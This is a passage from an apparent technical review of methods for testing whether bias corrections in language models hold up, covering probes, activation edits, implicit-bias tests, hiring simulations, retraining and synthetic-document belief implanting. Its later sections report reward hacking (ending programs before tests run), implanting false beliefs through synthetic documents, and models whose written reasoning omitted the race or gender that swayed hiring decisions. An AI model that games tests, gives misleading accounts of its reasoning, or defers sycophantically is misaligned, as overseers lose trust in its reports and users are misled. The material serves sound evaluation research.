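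Sycophancy doesn't fit the wrapper picture well. In four of the five model families in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, the pretrained model gave in to misleading cues less than 5% as often as its post-trained version. In OLMo-2, a model with published intermediate versions, the first stage of fine-tuning raised the share of known answers that the model abandoned from 5.3% to 57.7%. Here fine-tuning greatly strengthened a weak tendency and gave it a new direction in the activations. If ordinary fine-tuning can produce a change that large, a correction might be able to remove it, though the paper didn't test this.

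Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained Gemma-3-4B to ignore a user's suggested answer. They used either bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) or methods that keep the model's internal activations the same with and without the suggestion. For the activation-based methods, they then copied a single middle-layer activation from the corrected model into the original one. On questions where only the corrected model had resisted a wrong suggestion, this recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy. BCT acted on the same running total of activations but pushed it in a different direction. The correction is therefore concentrated, as it would be if it were a wrapper around the old behavior, but the experiment can't show whether the model's old response to the suggestion is still there.

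### Information the model holds but doesn't use

All the probes above detect presence, and a bias requires use. The frozen classifier makes the difference exact. If a photograph x shows a gull in front of a lake and x′ shows the same gull in front of a forest, the background changes the score by

w · (φ(x′) − φ(x))

A probe needs only the difference in brackets, but the effect on the answer also depends on w. Retraining the last layer can make their product zero without changing the difference. A probe on these features gives the same score for the biased and corrected classifiers, so the score can't measure bias.

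A model may need to represent the cue behind a bias to be fair. It has to represent gender to work out whom "she" refers to, and race to recognise a complaint about racial discrimination. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) cites evidence that alignment training can increase implicit bias by making a model less aware of race. Erasing a cue entirely would therefore be the wrong goal for many language models, though a bird classifier doesn't need to represent the forest in the background.

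To test for use, Shan and Mueller altered activations in Gemma-2-9B during two kinds of task. Matching names to a gender or race requires demographic knowledge, and matching occupations to them requires a stereotype. They split the activations into features with sparse autoencoders and defined the *indirect effect* of a feature f on an answer y as

effect of f = log p(y with f present) − log p(y with f set to zero)

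In one run, researchers switched off the 100 features per layer with the largest estimated effects. In a separate run, they switched off the 100 most strongly correlated with the demographic label, which a probe would tend to favour. Stereotyping here means the distance from an even split between groups.

| Features switched off | Recognition of names | Occupational stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, largest effect | +0.8% | −6.1% |
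| Race, largest effect | −2.1% | −34.2% |
| Race, strongest correlation | −14.5% | little change |

For race, the features that best indicated the group were mostly not the ones behind the stereotype, and switching them off reduced legitimate recognition more than it reduced the bias. These features came from the occupation task and the other two sets came from the name task, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. For gender, Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and recognition are largely separate, but this experiment gives that conclusion only limited support because 94% of the measured stereotyping remained.

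The ranking was reversed for education. Switching off the features with the largest effect raised the bias in the model's guesses about the degree an occupation requires by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for almost every occupation. Switching off the correlated features reduced the bias by about 31%.

Interventions, like probes, need controls. Any large change to a model's activations disturbs the model, so the experimenter should also test a random change of the same size. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, subtracting a bias's own direction restored 7–20% of the answers that the misleading cue had overturned, while subtracting a random direction restored fewer than 5%. The models used the bias's direction, but removing it left most of the overturned answers wrong.

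This check should also include tests on unrelated tasks. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) identified connections that carry bias in GPT-2 and Llama-2, and found that cutting them reduced the bias but could also harm the recognition of named people and places. The same component can carry a bias and support a useful ability, like the features in the skin-image model that responded to both lesions and patches.

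Together, the two kinds of test can give four results for a corrected model. The intervention consists of running the model on two inputs that differ only in the cue, then copying activations from one run into the other.

| Probe finds the cue | Copying changes the answer | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The bias is still active, unless the task needs the cue |
| Yes | No | The model represents the cue but doesn't use it on these inputs |
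| No | Yes | The probe is too simple, or reads the wrong layer or token |
| No | No | The best evidence of removal that these tests can give |

After a correction, people most often hope for the second result, but it is also the hardest to establish. A single intervention that has no effect is weak evidence, because another part of the network may carry the same information and compensate for the change. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) points out, for a much older kind of language model, that correcting an internal representation helps only if that representation is causally linked to what the model does. For a classifier, an additional test that takes little compute is to refit the last layer on biased data, as Orgad and colleagues did, which measures how readily the model could start using the cue again.

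## Checking whether the bias returns in other contexts or after further training

Behavioural tests show whether a corrected model goes back to using the cue in practice. The original bias test may not cover questions that test for the bias indirectly, prompts with details of a real job, or the model's behaviour after further training.

### Indirect tasks

Psychologists call a bias *explicit* if people express it when asked about a group, and *implicit* if it shows up in tasks such as word association. For language models, the two terms describe the kind of test, not whether the model has an unconscious mind.

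Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version that had gone through alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. They wrote 9,232 prompts in matched forms. An implicit prompt asks the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". The explicit form asks how far the model agrees that black is related to revolver and white to wallet. Other prompts use words for guilt and innocence or for good and bad traits. The table gives the share of answers that linked "black" with the negative word:

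| Test | Unbiased value | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment training nearly eliminated the explicit bias but made the implicit bias much stronger. Sun and colleagues then varied the implicit task. When the prompt made clear that the words were colours, the aligned model's score was 93.6%, almost the same as before. When they replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the score fell to 38.5%.

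They argue that the aligned model reads an ambiguous "black" as a colour, so the prompt doesn't trigger what the model learned about avoiding racial stereotypes. To test this in Llama 3 8B, they copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the association prompts into a second prompt, which asked whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour. They then measured how much the probabilities of "color" and "race" changed, and subtracted the change for "race" from the change for "color". In the aligned model, the result was +0.188 for the ambiguous prompts, +0.189 for prompts about colour and −0.345 for prompts with names. In the base model, it was −0.022 for the ambiguous prompts, so that model favoured neither reading.

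If the model treats the words as colours, the 91.4% may not measure racial bias. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever somebody could plausibly read it as racial. But when names made race clear, the aligned model's associations leaned slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a change of wording can get around alignment training, but weaker evidence that the model would treat Black people worse.

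Another limitation is that the aligned 8B model used to study the mechanism did not show the contrast between explicit fairness and implicit bias that the mechanism is supposed to explain. The model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts.

The remedy was to make the 8B model more aware of race. Pasting in activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%, and this worked best in the early layers. Fine-tuning worked better. Sun and colleagues used LoRA on 431 examples, in which an ambiguous question about black and white received an answer about race:

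| Layers trained | Implicit | Explicit | BBQ | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| 1–20 | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| 21–32 | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |

The two implicit bias results are about equally far from the unbiased value of 50%, so they give little support to the paper's conclusion that training the early layers reduces implicit bias more. Better reasons to prefer the early layers are the lower bias on BBQ and fewer evasive answers. A model trained this way might bring up race when somebody asks about black and white paint, which the tests did not cover.

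### Alignment steps and implicit bias

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, trained the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B with DPO on a public dataset of human preferences about harmless answers, and measured both kinds of bias every 100 steps. Explicit bias fell to almost nothing, while implicit bias stayed within a narrow range. In Sun and colleagues' larger model, by contrast, alignment training made implicit bias worse.

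In the implicit test, a model fills two blanks, as in "___ is good as ___ is bad", with names from a shuffled list. The answer counts as biased only if both names fit the stereotype. In the explicit test, the model rates its agreement with the completed stereotype on a five-point scale, and only "agree" and "strongly agree" count as biased.

These rules make the two scores hard to compare. A model can get a perfect explicit score by always answering "neutral", but the implicit test has no neutral option. There is also no single implicit score that an unbiased model should get. With five names from each group, a model that picks two at random produces the stereotype 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9), and one that always picks a name from each group, in random order, produces it 50% of the time. Six well-known chat models scored 27% to 46% for race, which is no evidence of a stereotype against Black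 people. They scored 73% to 100% for gender and occupation, which is much too high to be chance.

*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) avoids much of this difficulty by comparing explicit and implicit cues in question answering. When the context did not settle the answer, all eight open-weight models it compared were more biased with the implicit cues. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) extends the comparison to seven types of task and nine kinds of bias, including caste and region.

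The result can also depend on whether a model reasons before it answers. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, found that switching reasoning on significantly reduced implicit bias in some classes of model, across fifteen stereotypes. It did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups. A developer should therefore run indirect tests with the same reasoning setting users will have.

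Sun and colleagues' main comparison and Zhao and colleagues' experiment show that a large improvement on direct questions can occur without any improvement on indirect ones, so a correction trained on direct questions needs an indirect test. Both results concern general alignment training rather than a correction aimed at one bias, so they don't show that fine-tuning on counter-examples leaves implicit bias in place.

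### Realistic context

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide which job candidates to interview. The résumés were identical except for signals of race and gender, such as the name. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate. In this simple setup, the models treated the groups almost equally.

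Karvonen and Marks then added a real employer's name and location to the prompt, along with a description of its culture from its careers page. In some runs they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The instruction not to discriminate stayed in the prompt, but gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in the interview rates. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

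Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, as in Sun and colleagues' result with names. Deleting the mentions of diversity from the Meta careers page text left the gap about as large, so those phrases don't appear to explain it.

Small changes to the prompt affected the racial gap in ways that would have been hard to predict. When the prompt included Meta's details and asked for a plain yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6–9 points. When the models had to write out their reasoning first, there was no measurable gap. Adding the top-10% rule brought the gap back. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everybody.

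Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either as a factor. Removing names from the résumés did not eliminate the bias. Open models still favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni network of Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory.

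### Editing activations compared with prompting

Instructions had failed to keep the gaps closed, so Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of four open models while they ran. For each layer, they found the direction u, scaled to length 1, that separated the average activations for two groups, such as Black and white people. They then replaced every activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections on u. If those averages are 4 and 2, then b is 3, and every activation ends up with a projection of exactly 3. The later computation can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

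Removing the direction, as in the early work on word embeddings, would set every projection to 0. That also makes the groups equal, but in this example it moves one group's average activation by 4 units and the other's by 2, instead of moving each by 1. In practice, setting the projections to 0 left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, but they could still do so when the projections were moved to the midpoint.

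In the same settings where prompts had failed, the edit usually kept the gaps below 1 point and never left one above 2.5. The directions came from short artificial scenarios, but the edit still worked on real résumés. It also reduced the gap caused by college names, which suggests that the models had inferred race from them. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three of the models and by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B.

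The study compared prompts with activation editing, so it doesn't show how well a fine-tuned correction would have held up with the same details added. Its design could easily be reused to test this by surrounding the existing test items with the text the model will see in deployment. The study covered two racial groups and two genders, and most of its prompts had no detailed job description, so even these tests were simpler than real recruitment.

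Sun and colleagues strengthened the model's representation of race, while Karvonen and Marks neutralised it. Differences between the tasks probably explain this apparent contradiction. In word association, recognising that a question might concern race lets the model apply what it learned about stereotypes. In the hiring task, the models recognised race from the names and this influenced their decisions, so more awareness could have widened the gap. Whichever remedy a developer chooses should pass both kinds of test.

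### Relearning the bias on an ordinary task

Many developers fine-tune a corrected model for their own tasks. Kaneko and colleagues simulated this in 2022 with their BERT-era models. They had corrected the models by using counterfactual data augmentation, projecting out gender information at every layer, or increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They then fine-tuned the models to predict occupations from biographies, rate how similar two sentences are, and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

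All three corrections had improved scores on stereotype benchmarks. After fine-tuning, the corrected models were generally less biased than the uncorrected ones at rating similarity, but more biased on the other two tasks. Kaneko and colleagues think the similarity task did less harm because it had only 5,700 training examples, compared with 251,000 and 393,000 for the others.

They also measured the bias of two models every 500 steps. It rose on all three tasks, in both the corrected and uncorrected versions. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because a classifier starts with a new, untrained last layer, and its predictions can show little bias until it learns the task. Comparing the corrected and uncorrected models is therefore more informative than looking at the rise itself.

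The task data can teach a model bias in two ways. First, the texts may be unbalanced. In the data for judging whether one sentence follows from another, masculine words outnumbered feminine ones by 140,000 to 56,000. Second, the labels can be biased. Labeling "a woman is walking" as following from "a nurse is walking" teaches the model a stereotype, even though neither sentence is a stereotype by itself.

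Jin and colleagues concluded in 2021 that corrections survive fine-tuning, but Kaneko and colleagues point out that this study used one model and two datasets. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde reported in *RobustDebias* (2026) that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social bias in BERT models. Their method corrects the bias during fine-tuning, using the same general approach as Group DRO, so the correction doesn't have to survive that training.

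To separate a lost correction from a newly learned bias, a developer can put the original and corrected models through the same further training and compute

share of the correction retained = (O₁ − C₁) / (O₀ − C₀)

where O and C are the bias scores of the original and corrected models, before (0) and after (1) the training. Suppose the original model starts at 24 and the corrected one at 4, and training takes them to 30 and 20. The corrected model's score has risen by 16 points, which looks as if most of the correction has gone. But the new data raised the original model's score by 6 points too, and half of the 20-point difference remains.

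### Adding the correction after the other training

A developer can also reverse the order and apply the correction last. Liu and colleagues trained BiasUnlearn's LoRA weights on base models and then loaded them into the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, without further training. These are the StereoSet results:

| Model | Correction | SS | LMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | None | 65.2 | 89.9 |
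| | Transferred from the base model | 53.6 | 89.9 |
| | Trained on this model | 49.2 | 89.0 |
| Llama3-8B, instruction-tuned | None | 66.0 | 91.1 |
| | Transferred from the base model | 50.8 | 89.8 |
| | Trained on this model | 48.4 | 91.0 |

The transferred weights achieved most of the correction on average, with little effect on conversation or language tasks, but individual bias scores varied. In the Llama model, the score for religion went from 61.2 to 46.0, a slight reversal of the bias, and in the Mistral model the score for gender was still 57.3.

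Liu and colleagues infer that pretraining embeds the bias so firmly that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change it, and that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base will therefore be essentially unbiased. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) supports the first claim. It examined over 780 saved versions of language models and found that social biases appeared very early in pretraining and changed little overall in later stages, and that post-training mostly preserved the internal patterns that caused them. These findings don't match the large increase that Sun and colleagues found, perhaps because the tests differ.

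The second half doesn't follow from the transfer experiment. If T is the change that instruction tuning makes to the base weights W₀, the transferred model has the weights

W₀ + T + BA

A developer who corrects the base model first and tunes it afterwards gets W₀ + BA + T′. T′ can differ from T, because training starts from different weights, and it may undo part of BA. Kaneko and colleagues found that bias returned, but they tested this order, with much older models, so the two results are compatible.

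*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* recommends correcting bias during pretraining instead of relying on post-training. Its evidence comes from ordinary post-training, which wasn't designed to remove these biases, and Liu and colleagues found that a targeted correction can do much better, at least on StereoSet. A practical compromise is to keep BA, add it again after each later round of training, and repeat the bias tests each time.

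### Recovering removed facts

Research on *unlearning*, which tries to delete specific knowledge from a model, offers a stricter test of removal. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events. They applied an unlearning method to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so any improvement on the facts left out of retraining must come from information that was still in the weights.

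For facts learned in pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after every removal method tested, so most of the "removed" knowledge had only been hidden. For invented birthdays that the model had learned in extra fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35% with two of the three methods, not much more than guessing would give on four-option questions. Biases may behave the same way. If so, an experiment that installs a bias by fine-tuning and then removes it will make the correction look more thorough than it would be for a bias from pretraining.

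The 88% figure doesn't apply directly to biases, because a bias is a disposition, not a list of separate facts. If someone retrains a corrected model to agree with users about arithmetic and it then agrees with them about medicine, the old sycophancy may have been hidden in the weights, or the arithmetic examples may have taught the model a new habit that generalises. The second explanation doesn't work for unrelated dates, because learning some of them doesn't teach a model the others. A model may also easily rebuild a bias from knowledge it should keep, such as which names are usually women's.

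A better test is to retrain the corrected model on data that can't teach the bias. For sycophancy, that could be ordinary instructions in which no user states an opinion. For a gender stereotype, it could be text in which every occupation appears equally often with men and women. If the bias returns, it must have come from something the correction left in the model. Retraining on a few biased examples can still measure how fast the bias comes back, but the result needs to be compared with that of a model that never had the bias. If the bias came from pretraining, such a model may not exist.

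### Belief-depth tests for synthetic documents

A developer can also train a model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and textbook chapters, that all treat a statement as true. In principle, these documents could describe an assistant that doesn't defer to its users, instead of giving examples of one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply this method changes what a model treats as true. They implanted 24 false statements in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, such as the claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Each training set contained 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts.

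Their tests look for three properties.

- *Generality* means that the model uses the statement where nobody mentions it. They asked for the code of a smart oven, for safety rules in a commercial bakery, and for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment.
- *Robustness* means that the model keeps to the statement under pressure. One prompt told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the statement for four turns.
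- *Internal representation* means that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classify the implanted one as true.

The model trained on documents usually passed the tests. A model given the statement only in its prompt used it in related tasks but dropped it under pressure. Directly editing a few weights worked poorly in all of the tests. Training on documents worked less well for statements that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. A probe designed to find a difference could still distinguish most of the implanted statements from true ones.

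The first two kinds of test need little change to work for a bias correction. Testers could ask a model corrected for sycophancy to write marking guidelines for a debating contest, then check whether the guidelines reward agreeing with the judge. They could also have a user insist on a point for several turns. However, Slocum and colleagues tested only factual beliefs and mention values and norms as an open question.

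### Passing the tests and failing in later training

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that a model could pass such tests even though the change failed to have its intended effect. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in its training task, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this sometimes also become harmful in unrelated ways. Telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable can prevent this wider harm, so Jose and Stastny tried to teach it the same thing beforehand with about 56,000 synthetic documents.

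Llama 3.3 70B appeared to accept the documents' message. It described reward hacking favourably, held to this view in debates and approved more of its own exploits. Reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests then trained it to exploit the flaws nearly every time. Afterwards it was more harmful than models that had learned the same exploits without reading the documents. Its four training runs had combined scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents. Putting the message in the prompt during training worked as intended.

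A second experiment rules out the simplest explanation, that documents can't influence later training at all. About 19,000 documents linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, which the model hadn't previously associated. After the same reinforcement learning, the model used that kind of moral reasoning much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but, at this scale, can't reliably override an existing one.

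This result is worrying because correcting a bias usually means overriding an old association. However, the experiment used LoRA on one model and one set of tasks, and Jose and Stastny say more documents or full fine-tuning might work better. They also concede that the line between new and old associations is blurred. Documents about a behaviour also differ from counter-examples, which train the behaviour itself. The result is still a good reason to put a corrected model through its next stage of training before trusting a good score.

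### Tests in order of cost

The first three tests below only require running the model. The later ones need several training runs, because results vary between runs. All the tests need the original model as a comparison.

1. Put the existing test items into the text that surrounds them in real use, including the system prompt, company details and any strict selection rule. Try both direct answers and answers after reasoning, and compare decisions instead of reading explanations.
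2. Test the bias indirectly, with names, colleges or word associations. Work out what an unbiased model would score, include a version in which the cue is unambiguous, and offer "neither" as an option where the direct test allows a neutral answer.
3. Apply pressure over several turns, and set tasks where the bias would matter but nobody mentions it.
4. Fine-tune both models briefly with LoRA on data that can't teach the bias. Measure the bias every few hundred steps and compute the share of the correction retained.
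5. Fine-tune both models on the data for the intended job. If the correction fades, add it again afterwards or build it into that training, and repeat the first three tests.
6. If the model will go through reinforcement learning, run a small version of that stage on both models. This is the most expensive test, and a developer who plans no further training and keeps the weights private can skip it, along with the two before it.
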